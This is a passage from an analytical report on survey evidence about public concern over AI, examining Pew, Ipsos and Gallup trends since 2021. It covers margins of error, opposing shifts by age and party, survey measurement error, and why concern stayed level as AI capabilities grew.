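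These results make it unlikely that a general attachment to tradition explains wariness about AI. They don't refute Ipsos's idea, because traditional morality is different from satisfaction with the economy or one's place in it.

### Testing the explanations together

Kiss and Rosa-García come closest to comparing several national explanations directly. They began with the finding that people in emerging economies are more accepting of AI than people in advanced economies. Controlling for democracy reduced this gap by 35% to 40%. After they also controlled for GDP per person, age, sex, education and self-reported knowledge of AI, the gap was small or statistically insignificant. People in less democratic countries were still more accepting of AI and more likely to consider it trustworthy, but the link between democracy and trust in AI was no longer statistically significant.

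The full analysis uses 11 factors to explain 47 national averages, so some of the patterns it finds could easily be due to chance. Because it uses only averages, it also can't show whether supporters of democracy within a country are more sceptical of AI.

A multilevel study avoids this problem by analysing each person's answer together with facts about their country. Flanders and Nungsari cite Wang's (2025) analysis of 20 countries, which found that both individual and national factors matter for how people see AI. They also summarise Rice and Wu (2025), who studied 32,330 people in 20 economies. Education, awareness of AI, religiosity, support for science and trust in institutions were all related to people's opinions, but mostly weakly, and meaningful differences between economies remained. Flanders and Nungsari's own analysis of values allows each country its own baseline. This is a sound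 way to study people within countries, but the baseline combines all national differences, so it can't show whether income or politics explains them.

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 10,000 people how much they feared AI in different jobs, which psychological traits each job requires, such as warmth or fairness, and how far AI could have those traits. People were more afraid of AI in a job when they saw a bigger mismatch between the traits required and those AI could have. National differences in these beliefs helped predict which countries were most afraid of AI in roles such as doctor or judge. This finding links individual beliefs to national differences in fear better than a correlation with GDP does, but it doesn't explain why beliefs about what AI can be differ so much between countries.

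None of these studies tests income, trust in regulators and economic hopes together as explanations of worry. On current evidence, income itself matters less than simple comparisons suggest, and the evidence for democracy is stronger, at least as an explanation of acceptance of AI. Optimism about science and technology most reliably predicts differences between people in the same country. Trust in government and hopes for the economy are plausible explanations, but nobody has shown that either forms before people's opinions of AI do.

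## How concern has changed since 2021

Most factors that might explain differences between countries, such as national income and democracy, change slowly, but worry about AI can change fast, as it did in the United States in 2023. Answers to Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI then hardly changed for three years, but answers to other questions did change.

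### The American series

Pew has asked its balance question six times. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results for US adults:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
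| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The margin of error for the June 2026 survey was 1.8 points. If the earlier surveys had about the same margin, the margin for a change between any two of them is

√(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points

Only the 14-point rise in 2023 clearly exceeds the margin of error. Pew would have had to survey only about 100 people each time for a rise that large to fall within it. The other changes were +1, −1, −1 and +2 points, and any of them could be due to chance. Rounding makes these small changes a little more uncertain. For example, the rise from 50% to 52% in the last year could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points.

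Several small steps in one direction can still add up to a trend, so it is worth looking at the last four surveys together. If we treat them as one year apart, the straight line that fits them best falls by 0.1 points a year. The margin for that slope is the margin for one survey divided by the square root of 5, a number that comes from the spacing of the four dates:

1.8 / √5 = 0.8 points a year

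Concern could therefore have been falling by up to 0.9 points a year or rising by up to 0.7. A steady rise of 2 points a year would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

As the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose in 2023, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. The shift looks larger or smaller depending on how the answers are grouped. The share who were at least as concerned as excited was already 84% and rose only to 88%, while the share who were at least as excited as concerned fell from 61% to 46%.

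Excitement had already dropped from 18% to 15% between 2021 and 2022. Margins of error are narrower for small shares, about 1.9 points in this case, so chance would not usually produce a 3-point change. But Pew also changed the question between the surveys, so it is unclear whether people became less excited or just reacted differently to the new wording.

### Could the jump be an artefact?

Changes in how a pollster asks a question can look like changes in opinion. In its 2021 question, Pew defined "artificial intelligence computer programs" before asking about their increased use in daily life. Since 2022, Pew has asked simply about AI, without defining it in the question.

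The share who were more concerned rose by one point when the wording changed. The new wording may still have had an effect, since a real change in opinion could have cancelled it out. But the change in wording doesn't affect the jump between December 2022 and August 2023, because Pew used the same wording both times.

Even when the wording is identical, earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers, and a survey that opens with the dangers of AI might make people sound more worried. But an effect of 14 points would be very large, and to explain the results it would have to have stayed about the same size in the three surveys since.

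A change in how people took the survey can't explain the jump either. Pew Research Center states that its American Trends Panel surveys were fully online from October 2016 to June 2024, which includes the surveys before and after the jump. Pew added telephone interviews after that, so they could only have affected results from the period when concern was flat. Their effect is probably tiny. In June 2026, 3.6% of respondents answered by telephone. Even if these people were 20 percentage points more likely to say they were concerned than they would have been online, the national figure would rise by only about 0.7 points, assuming weighting leaves their share of the sample roughly unchanged.

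Another pollster also found a jump, using a different question and different respondents, which is the best evidence that the change was real. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) reports that the share of people who said AI products and services made them nervous rose by an average of 12 points across 24 countries, with an increase in every one. If opinion had not changed and each country's result had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 24 rises would be about 1 in 17 million.

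The two surveys also help to date the change. Ipsos carried out its earlier survey in December 2021 and finished the later one on 9 June 2023, so the rise in nervousness could have happened at any time in between. Pew's figures make 2022 unlikely, at least in the United States, because concern had risen by only a point by mid-December of that year, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. If nervousness and concern moved together among Americans, most of the increase took place in the first half of 2023.

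People had not noticed much more AI in their lives by then. In the Ipsos survey, 49% said AI products had significantly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, about the same as in December 2021. The share who said they knew which products use AI had barely changed either.

### The worldwide series

Nearly all of the rise in Ipsos's worldwide average also came in a single step:

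| Interviews | AI products make them nervous |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | 39% |
| May–June 2023 | 52% |
| April–May 2024 | 50% |
| March–April 2025 | 53% |
| 2026 | 50% |

The first figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which describes the 52% as 13 points higher than in "2022". Ipsos published the first survey that year, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) confirms that the interviews took place in late 2021. The label could therefore lead readers to think the rise happened within a year, when the surveys were 18 months apart. The 13-point figure also compares two different lists of countries, which is probably why it is one point higher than the 12 points Ipsos calculated for the countries in both surveys.

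The changing list of countries also affects the later figures. Among the 29 countries that took part in all three years, the average was 51.5% in 2023, 50.4% in 2024 and 52.6% in 2025, so the rise in 2025 was about 2 points rather than 3.

The worldwide average fell by 3 points in 2026, but some of the fall may be due to a change in which countries were surveyed. Israel, the least nervous country in 2026 at 30%, was not in the 2025 survey. Adding one country at that level to the 30 surveyed in 2025 would have lowered that year's average by 0.7 points. Nervousness changed little in the five countries mentioned earlier with figures for both years. It rose by 3 points in Canada, 2 in Japan and 1 in Britain, stayed the same in Australia and fell by 2 in India.

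Excitement about AI products fell much more gradually, by one percentage point a year, from 54% in 2023 to 51% in 2026. Changes in the list of countries affect these averages too, so the decline may not be real. If it is, people worldwide have become slightly less enthusiastic without becoming more nervous.

After the 2024 survey, Ipsos suggested that worry might have peaked as people grew used to AI, or might have levelled off only temporarily and would rise again as AI spread into schools, workplaces and entertainment. Two more surveys haven't shown which is right, because the average has neither kept falling nor clearly risen above its 2023 level.

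### National changes behind a flat average

An average can stay flat while individual countries change a lot, as long as the changes roughly cancel out. The next table shows the share of people who were nervous about AI products in some of the countries that changed most between 2023 and 2025, and in the United States and Britain. The figures come from Ipsos (2025), whose 2024 results match those in the previous year's report.

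| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Hungary | 46% | 44% | 55% |
| Chile | 54% | 51% | 60% |
| Colombia | 45% | 48% | 56% |
| United States | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Britain | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| South Africa | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 43% | 44% |

Ipsos surveys only about 500 people in many countries, so a country's results can change noticeably by chance. It gives a credibility interval of plus or minus 5 points for 500 people and 3.5 points for 1,000. By the usual rule for differences, a change between two years would need to exceed about 7 points in the smaller samples, or 5 points in the larger ones, before chance became an unlikely explanation. These thresholds are rough because the respondents are mostly online volunteers.

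In 2025 the rises in India, Hungary, Chile and Colombia passed that test, and the 7-point fall in South Africa narrowly failed it. Chance alone would typically produce one or two changes this large among 30 countries, so at least some of the four rises are probably real. The four rises together account for about two-thirds of the net rise across the 29 countries. In the other 25, nervousness rose by an average of 0.8 points.

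India's figures deserve less trust than the others, even though its sample is larger. In 2023 Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face and the rest online. If the share interviewed face to face varied from year to year, the results could have changed even if opinion did not.

Excitement changed even more sharply in some countries from 2025 to 2026. It fell from 45% to 37% in Germany and from 37% to 29% in Britain, and rose from 61% to 68% in South Africa, while the worldwide average fell by only one point. The German and British falls are too large to attribute to chance if Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, as it did in 2023. The South African rise is borderline, because the sample there was half the size.

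Britain also illustrates why a stable level of nervousness doesn't mean that opinion as a whole is stable:

| Britain | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 65% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
| Excited | 42% | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| Excited minus nervous | −23 | −26 | −24 | −33 |

Britons were slightly less nervous about AI in 2026 than in 2023. However, the balance between the two feelings became 10 points more negative, and nearly all of that change came in the last year. The 2026 figures are from Ipsos, which called the British much more cautious than the rest of the world.

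### Concern by country in Pew's surveys

Pew's international surveys suggest some growth in concern outside the United States. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 50% in Canada, from 49% to 53% in Australia and from 48% to 52% in Brazil. In the United States, it rose from 50% to 52% over about the same period.

The margin for a change in one country is roughly 4 points, the same as for a difference between two countries. Canada's rise is just large enough to stand out, while those in Australia and Brazil are borderline. The three together are more convincing. Their average rise is 4.3 points, and the margin for an average of three independent changes is smaller:

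4 / √3 = 2.3 points

Choosing these three countries probably exaggerates the rise somewhat without explaining all of it. They ranked near the top in 2026, and a country is more likely to do so in a year when its figure has gone up, whether through a real change or chance. But all three also ranked high in 2025. Chance might have raised their figures that year too, in which case they would tend to fall in the next survey.

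In South Korea and Israel, more people were still mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned in 2026, as in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey.

Ipsos's results for Australia are also a reason for caution, because nervousness there was 67% in both years. Both findings can be right, because Pew's figure can rise when excitement fades, even if concern does not grow.

### American questions with changing answers

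The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, while Pew's results stayed flat. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 8-point rise. A rise that size would slightly exceed the margin of error even for simple random samples of 300 people, and national polls normally interview at least 1,000.

Gallup's results dipped after 2023 but were back to about the same level by 2026. If Gallup had polled only in those two years, its results would have looked as flat as Pew's. Answers to YouGov's question about AI ending the human race followed a similar pattern.

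Pew's own figures dip by 2 points between 2023 and 2025 and then recover, but the movement is within the margin of error. Americans may really have become less worried in 2024 and early 2025, with Pew's question barely detecting the change. Or they may have become less convinced of particular dangers while the balance of their feelings about AI in daily life stayed the same. The three pollsters asked different questions on different dates, so their results can't show which happened.

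In 2026, 52% chose Gallup's middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, somewhat fewer than in the past. Some of the growth in negative answers therefore came with a smaller middle group, as in Pew's series in 2023.

Even in Pew's surveys, the flat trend is specific to one question. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, well beyond the margin of error. McClain and Park (2026) also report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern kept rising among adults under 30 after it had stopped rising among older people, a difference that the stable overall figure hides.

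### The October 2026 survey

Pew surveyed Americans again from 12 to 18 October 2026, this time about AI's effects on society and on their own lives, how it should be regulated and how much control they have over it. Park reports that more people worried that AI was moving too fast, and that young adults drove the sharp rise in expectations that AI would harm the environment and school education. The survey also asked whether AI will cause major harm to humans, and Park (2026) breaks down the answers by age in the *Appendix*.

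The sample was large enough to detect fairly small changes. According to Pew Research Center, 5,273 of the 5,959 panel members it selected took part, which gives a margin of error of 1.5 points. Compared with an earlier survey that had a margin of 1.8 points, the margin for a change would be

√(1.5² + 1.8²) = 2.3 points

Pew surveyed extra adults under 30 to measure their views more precisely, then weighted their answers to match their share of the population. The extra young people alone therefore can't explain why the national results became more negative. Telephone interviews are also an unlikely explanation, since only 236 people answered that way.

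Views of AI and the speed of its progress already leaned negative in February, including among younger adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC. That result comes from a single survey, so it supports Pew's finding that worry about the pace of AI is common but can't show that it has grown.

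It is unclear whether Pew repeated its balance question in October, because the question is not among the subjects that Pew lists for the survey. The last known result is the 52% from June, before the public warnings from Anthropic researchers in September. People had become more pessimistic about schools, the environment and the pace of AI by October, but these findings don't show whether the headline figure stayed at 52% or rose.

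### What "flat" is true of

The claim that public concern has levelled off is best supported by American adults' answers to Pew's balance question between August 2023 and June 2026. Ipsos surveys provide some independent support for most of that period: the share of Americans who said AI products made them nervous was 63% in 2023 and 64% in 2024 and 2025. However, Ipsos mostly surveys volunteers and asks about one feeling at a time.

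The Ipsos worldwide average changed little from 2023 to 2026, staying between 50% and 53%. It covers about 30 countries, and concern changed considerably in several of them. Few of the countries are in Africa, so the average is weak evidence about most of that continent.

American concern about AI in general has not been flat since 2023. The belief that AI does more harm than good fell and then rose again, as did worry about human extinction, and expectations of job losses grew. The claim that concern has been flat also does not extend back to 2021 or, so far, past June 2026.

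## Steady totals and changing individuals

A flat total means only that the net change from one survey to the next is close to zero. The gross change, the number of people who switched in either direction, can still be large. Pew's balance question shows almost no net change among American adults between August 2023 and June 2026, but its results by age group and party show that many people did switch.

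### Age groups moving in opposite directions

Young Americans grew much more concerned about AI over those three years, while people aged 50 to 64 grew less concerned. McClain and Park give the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
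| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

In 2023, concern jumped by 13 to 16 points in every age group. The groups diverged only afterwards.

Each group affects the national total in proportion to its size. Roughly 20% of American adults are under 30, 34% are aged 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 22% are older. These shares are approximate, but they are close enough to show what happens to the total:

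(0.20 × 13) + (0.34 × 3) − (0.24 × 12) − (0.22 × 2) = +0.3 points

The total was 52% at both dates because a rise among young people almost exactly cancelled out a fall among people aged 50 to 64.

Chance is unlikely to explain either of these changes. Even if Pew had surveyed only 300 people in an age group each time, the margin of error for a change would be about 8 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The small changes in the other two groups could easily be due to chance.

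Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were mainly excited about AI rose only from 7% to 8%, so nearly all of the fall in concern must have been offset by increases in the share who chose the middle option or gave no answer. Among adults under 30, the share who were mainly excited fell from 17% to 11%.

The national total changes when the age groups move in the same direction, as they did on jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 12 points among those under 30, 8 points among those aged 30 to 49, 3 points among those aged 50 to 64 and 5 points among those 65 and older. Weighted in the same way, these changes add up to 7 points, matching the national rise from 64% to 71%.

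The people in an age group also change. Someone who was 28 in 2023 was no longer under 30 in 2026, and someone who was 16 had become an adult. By 2026, about a quarter of the under-30 group was new. For these newcomers alone to have raised the group's concern by 13 points, they would have had to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced. A gap that large is hard to believe, which means many young adults must have changed their answers.

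### Democrats and Republicans

Concern also moved in opposite directions in the two main parties. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Roser reports that it was 56% by June 2026, compared with 49% among Republicans.

Republican concern fell after 2023. The size of the fall can be estimated from the national total, if we assume that Democrats and people who lean Democratic make up about half of adults. For the total to be 52% in 2023, everyone else must have averaged

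(52% − 0.5 × 46%) / 0.5 = 58%

The same calculation for June 2026 gives 48%, a point away from the actual Republican figure, so the method seems reasonably accurate. Republicans were therefore about 12 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023 and 7 points less concerned in 2026, even though the total was the same.

As with age, concern rose in both groups before they diverged. Concern among people who were not Democrats was an estimated 43% in 2021, so it rose by about 15 points among both Democrats and non-Democrats by 2023.

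Some of the later divergence could come from people changing party, but this is unlikely to account for a 19-point swing in the gap between the parties. A worried Republican who becomes a Democrat changes both parties' figures even if her view of AI stays the same. However, few Americans switch. In one of the panels analysed in *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times*, people's positions on a seven-point scale of party loyalty had a correlation of 0.946 between the first two interviews and 0.863 over seven years, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position.

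### How much switching a flat total can hide

These group figures set a minimum for the gross change. If the two halves of the population each moved 10 points in opposite directions and nobody changed party, at least 10% of adults must have switched into or out of the "more concerned" group. The age figures give a lower minimum of about 7%.

The true number is probably higher, because people within a group can also switch in opposite directions. Even a group whose total never moves may contain many people who change their answers. The table shows an invented group of 100 people who answered the same question in two years:

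| | Concerned in second year | Not concerned in second year | Total in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned in first year | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Not concerned in first year | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total in second year | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Concern is 52% in both years, but 24 people switched, 12 in each direction. The same totals are possible with no switchers, or with as many as 96 if all 48 unconcerned people became concerned and 48 of the 52 concerned people stopped being concerned. Only a panel study can fill in the four cells of this table.

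### How random answers look like change

Filling in the cells doesn't settle the matter, because some apparent switchers haven't changed their minds. They may have misread the question, clicked on the wrong answer or been in an unusual mood. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on a question with two answers, and each person gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. Someone appears to switch if exactly one of the two answers is wrong:

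apparent switchers = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

An error rate of 5% makes 9.5% of people appear to switch, and a rate of 10% makes 18% appear to switch. At a rate of about 14%, random error alone would produce the 24 switchers in the table.

Real surveys contain about this much inconsistency. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people to choose between two options, such as invented election candidates, and then repeated the identical question a few questions later. On average across 53 surveys, 23% gave a different answer, though hardly anyone can have had a reason to change their mind in so short a time. The rate may differ for a question about AI, since choosing between candidates with long lists of features is harder than saying how one feels.

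People with genuinely mixed feelings may be inconsistent without making any mistake. Take the Indian woman who told Gallup that she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried about AI. If she had to choose one answer and did so at random in those proportions, she would give different answers on two occasions 42% of the time:

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Her feelings would be the same both times. Jenke and King think much inconsistency arises this way, from chance in how people turn their beliefs into answers.

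In one experiment, researchers told people there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four offices. Always choosing A gives the best chance of a good result, but 45% of people mixed their choices. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did so. Some of these people may have split their votes deliberately, to be fair or to hedge, so the experiments probably overstate how much of the behaviour is random.

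### Do people have settled opinions?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what such inconsistency means. Philip Converse made the most pessimistic case in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlations between their answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5, on questions politicians had been fighting over for years. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews Converse's argument and the replies to it.

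Converse did not think people were really changing their minds. The totals had barely moved, so real changes would have had to cancel out almost perfectly. Answers given four years apart were also about as similar as answers given two years apart, whereas real changes should accumulate over time.

He proposed instead that the public consisted of two groups, one with firm opinions that never changed and one with no opinion, whose members picked answers at random, perhaps to avoid looking ignorant or to be polite to the interviewer. This model fitted one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, almost perfectly, and the others fairly well. In the most extreme case, the random group would have been up to 80% of the public.

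Converse's critics accepted that few people had really changed their minds, but argued that people have stable opinions that survey questions measure badly. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much inconsistency vague questions and answer categories would produce, and concluded that they accounted for nearly all the inconsistency Converse had found.

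The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose opinion is evenly split on a question with two answers, and 23% of people switch between two surveys. In Converse's model, 46% of people answer at random and half of them switch. In the simplest version of the measurement-error model, everyone has an opinion but gives the wrong answer 13% of the time. Both models predict that 65.5% of people would give the same answer in all three of three surveys. Over four surveys, Converse's model predicts 60% and the other predicts 57%, so researchers would need a large panel to detect the difference. Converse's close fit over three surveys is therefore weaker evidence for his model than it seems, at least for questions on which opinion is evenly split.

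There is good evidence that some survey answers are based on little knowledge or thought. Smith describes experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which the share of people answering "don't know" typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points when the question offered that option. He also cites a Gallup survey in which 96% of Americans gave an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, although a quarter did not know whether it was balanced at the time.

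But Smith doubts that people divide neatly into those with opinions and those without. Someone who has never thought about a question may still understand it and answer with an honest first reaction. Many answers about AI are probably like this, especially from people who have heard little about it.

Jenke and King reject both traditional explanations as the main cause of inconsistent answers. They improved the wording of four questions from a major American election survey, but people's answers were no more consistent. This is evidence that bad wording doesn't cause most of the inconsistency, though four questions are a small test. They also argue that if people generally lacked opinions, survey researchers could not have replicated so many findings about what different people think.

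The results of Pew's question limit how far Converse's model could apply to concern about AI. If people without an opinion were equally likely to pick each of the three answers, a third of them would say they were more excited than concerned. Only 9% of Americans gave that answer in June 2026, so at most 27% could have been answering this way, and only if nobody was really excited. More people could be answering without much thought if they tend to pick the middle option.

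### What totals can still show

Even if many individual answers are unreliable, the total may still be reliable. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, studied American survey questions about government policy from 1935 to the late 1980s. Of 1,128 questions that pollsters had asked more than once, 58% showed no statistically significant change, which required a shift of about 6 percentage points. When opinion did change significantly, they could nearly always connect the change to events, news or gradual changes in society.

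They give two reasons why totals can be steadier than individual opinions. Random errors in different people's answers tend to cancel out, and so do temporary changes of opinion in opposite directions. They also note that totals differ too much from one question to another for everybody to be answering at random. Pew's results for AI support this point. If everybody had answered at random, concern would not have jumped 14 points in 2023, because answers would have split in about the same way before and after.

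Random errors cancel completely only when opinion is evenly divided, however. With two possible answers and an error rate of e,

measured share = e + (1 − 2e) × true share

If 52% of people are truly concerned and 10% of answers are wrong, the survey will show 51.6%. But if only 5% are truly excited, it will show 14%, because there are many more unexcited people who could be wrongly counted as excited than excited people who could be missed. Random error therefore affects Pew's figure for concern less than its figure for excitement, which may be too high.

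Random error also makes real changes look smaller. At an error rate of 13%, a survey would show only 74% of any change, so a real rise of 4 points would look like 3. This could make Pew's line slightly flatter than the real trend, but it could not hide a large one.

Page and Shapiro's argument fits the changes by age and party less well. They describe temporary changes in individuals' views that cancel out, leaving a total that reflects people's lasting views. The changes among young adults and Democrats went in one direction for several years and were not obviously temporary. They cancelled out in the total only because other people happened to be moving the other way. The total of 52% still accurately measures how many Americans are mainly concerned, but it shows little about who they are.

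### Studies that follow the same people

Only a few studies have surveyed the same people repeatedly about AI, and most come from Finland. *Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 827 Finnish adults twice, both times before April 2023. It measured negative attitudes as the average response, on a scale from 1 to 7, to eight statements such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous".

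The average barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.74, but individuals moved much more. People's scores typically differed from their own two-survey average by 0.50 points, which means that their two scores were typically about 1 point apart. Together with the spread of scores in each survey, 1.23 and 1.19, this gives an estimate of the correlation between the two:

(1.23² + 1.19² − 1.00²) / (2 × 1.23 × 1.19) = 0.66

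This assumes that the 0.50 measures distance from each person's own average, as is usual in this kind of analysis. If it measured the spread of the changes, the correlation would be 0.92. That seems too high, because the scale's reliability, or how consistently people answer its statements, was only 0.88.

A correlation of 0.66 means that people who were negative about AI in the first survey were mostly still negative in the second, but individual attitudes moved a lot. Attitudes to AI were clearly less stable than party loyalty in the United States. Correcting for the scale's imperfect reliability raises the correlation to about 0.75, so errors on individual statements explain only part of the movement. The rest could be real change or passing moods. Two surveys are not enough to distinguish real change from random fluctuation (Zaller and Feldman, 1992).

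Some of the changes in people's answers seem to have been more than noise. People who came to feel more in control of how they used new technology, or more connected to others through it, also tended to become less negative about AI. Random answers would not produce this pattern, though a good mood on the day of the survey might improve all of these answers.

Other panels cover the years in which AI chatbots became popular. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) followed 1,226 people in Finland from 2021 to 2024, asking about 12 uses of AI, including medicine, teaching and defence. Again, people became more positive when they felt more connected to others through technology. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, used three rounds of interviews with 8,806 people in six European countries. People with more political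 trust had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. Both studies analyse which factors are associated with people's attitudes, not how many people switched between positive and negative views.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year and reported that both their positive and their negative attitudes to AI weakened, even as they felt more dependent on it. Pew's balance question could miss such a change, because someone whose excitement and concern fade equally can give the same answer as before. Because the sample is so small, the study is weak evidence that this is happening in the wider population.

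Long panels also lose people. By early 2026, the fourth round of WorkAI, a survey of Finnish workers, included 1,437 people, or 68% of the original sample. If people with firm opinions are more likely to stay, opinion in the remaining sample will look more stable than it is among the public.

A survey described as longitudinal may not follow the same individuals. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey as longitudinal, but the survey excludes people who took part in earlier rounds, so it is a repeated cross-section.

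The most promising source for the United States is the *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, from Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien. The institute surveyed an American sample six times, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. Pew does not appear to have published how the same panel members answered its balance question in different years, so nobody knows how many of the Americans who were mainly concerned about AI in 2023 still were in 2026.

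To separate real change from noise, researchers could ask the same people again after a short interval and then after a long one. Suppose 18% give a different answer after two weeks, when hardly anyone has really changed their mind, and 30% do after a year. Random error hides some real switchers as well as creating false ones, so the share who really changed is larger than the 12-point difference:

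(30% − 18%) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 19%

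## Why concern can stay level while AI advances

Many Americans changed their answers about AI after 2023, but about as many moved away from worry as towards it. That is surprising if one accepts a simple argument:

1. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026.
2. As AI becomes more capable, people become more concerned about it.
3. Concern should therefore have risen.

On Pew's balance question, concern didn't rise. Either a premise is false, or worry grew in a way that the question doesn't pick up.

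### How far AI advanced

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon in June 2026, the date of Pew's latest result, would have been roughly 10 hours, ten times the figure for March 2025.

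Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, METR (2026) gives a 95% range from under two hours to over twenty. The pace at which time horizons grow is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

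Models have improved less at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the first premise holds, though more clearly for programming than for work in general.

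The second premise could fail in several ways. Here are five explanations for the flat line, each with a prediction that surveys could check:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The question can't register stronger worry among people already concerned | More people are "very" concerned, while the total stays the same |
| Most people don't see the advances | The public rates today's AI well below the ratings of people who work on it |
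| People already expected the advances | Forecasts stay the same as AI improves |
| General attitudes to institutions and the economy anchor the answer | Concern follows those attitudes and not AI's abilities |
| The change went into salience | AI climbs in rankings of issues |

More than one of these can be true.

### Worry that the question can't register

Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 would give Pew the same answer both times. If many of the 52% changed in this way, worry grew even though the percentage stayed level.

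A simple model shows how much the line could hide. Suppose each person has a level of net worry, meaning concern minus excitement, and that these levels follow a bell curve across the population. People answer "more concerned" if their level is above a cut-off. Then

share concerned = Φ( (average worry − cut-off) / standard deviation )

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If average worry is exactly at the cut-off, the share is Φ(0), or 50%. If everybody then becomes more worried by 0.1 standard deviations, it is Φ(0.1), or 54%.

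A small general rise in worry therefore moves the share by 4 points. The effect is this large because the curve is highest in the middle, so many people are close to the cut-off. If only 10% of people gave the worried answer, the same rise would add less than 2 points. Pew's share is near 50%, so its question is about as sensitive to a general rise in worry as a question of this type can be.

The margin of error for a change in Pew's series is about 2.5 points, which corresponds to

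0.1 × 2.5 / 4 = 0.06 standard deviations

The jump from 38% to 52% in 2023 was 0.36 standard deviations. Any rise in worry among Americans in general after August 2023 was probably no more than about a sixth as large.

This limit assumes that everyone's worry moves together. If only the concerned 52% became more worried, each by half a standard deviation, average worry would rise by 0.26 standard deviations, but Pew would still report that 52% were concerned.

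Opinion is unlikely to have polarised broadly, with worried people becoming more worried and excited people more excited, because some people would then have moved from the middle option to the excited side. If the spread of opinion had grown by 20% while the concerned share stayed at 52%, the mainly excited share would have risen from 10% to about 14% under the model. It was 9% in June 2026. The calculation treats the middle option as a midpoint, which it isn't for people with strong feelings both ways.

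Excitement and concern might also have grown together and cancelled out, but Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, and its worldwide averages for both were slightly lower in 2026 than in 2023. In its American surveys, nervousness was steady at least until 2025.

That leaves the possibility that worry deepened only among people who were already concerned. Testing this requires asking people repeatedly how worried they are. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, took a first step in November and December 2025 by surveying 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel. Respondents picked the harms from AI that concerned them from a list of 20, then rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Where groups of Americans disagreed about AI, they differed mostly in how strongly they felt. This suggests that a question without degrees of worry would miss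 some of these differences.

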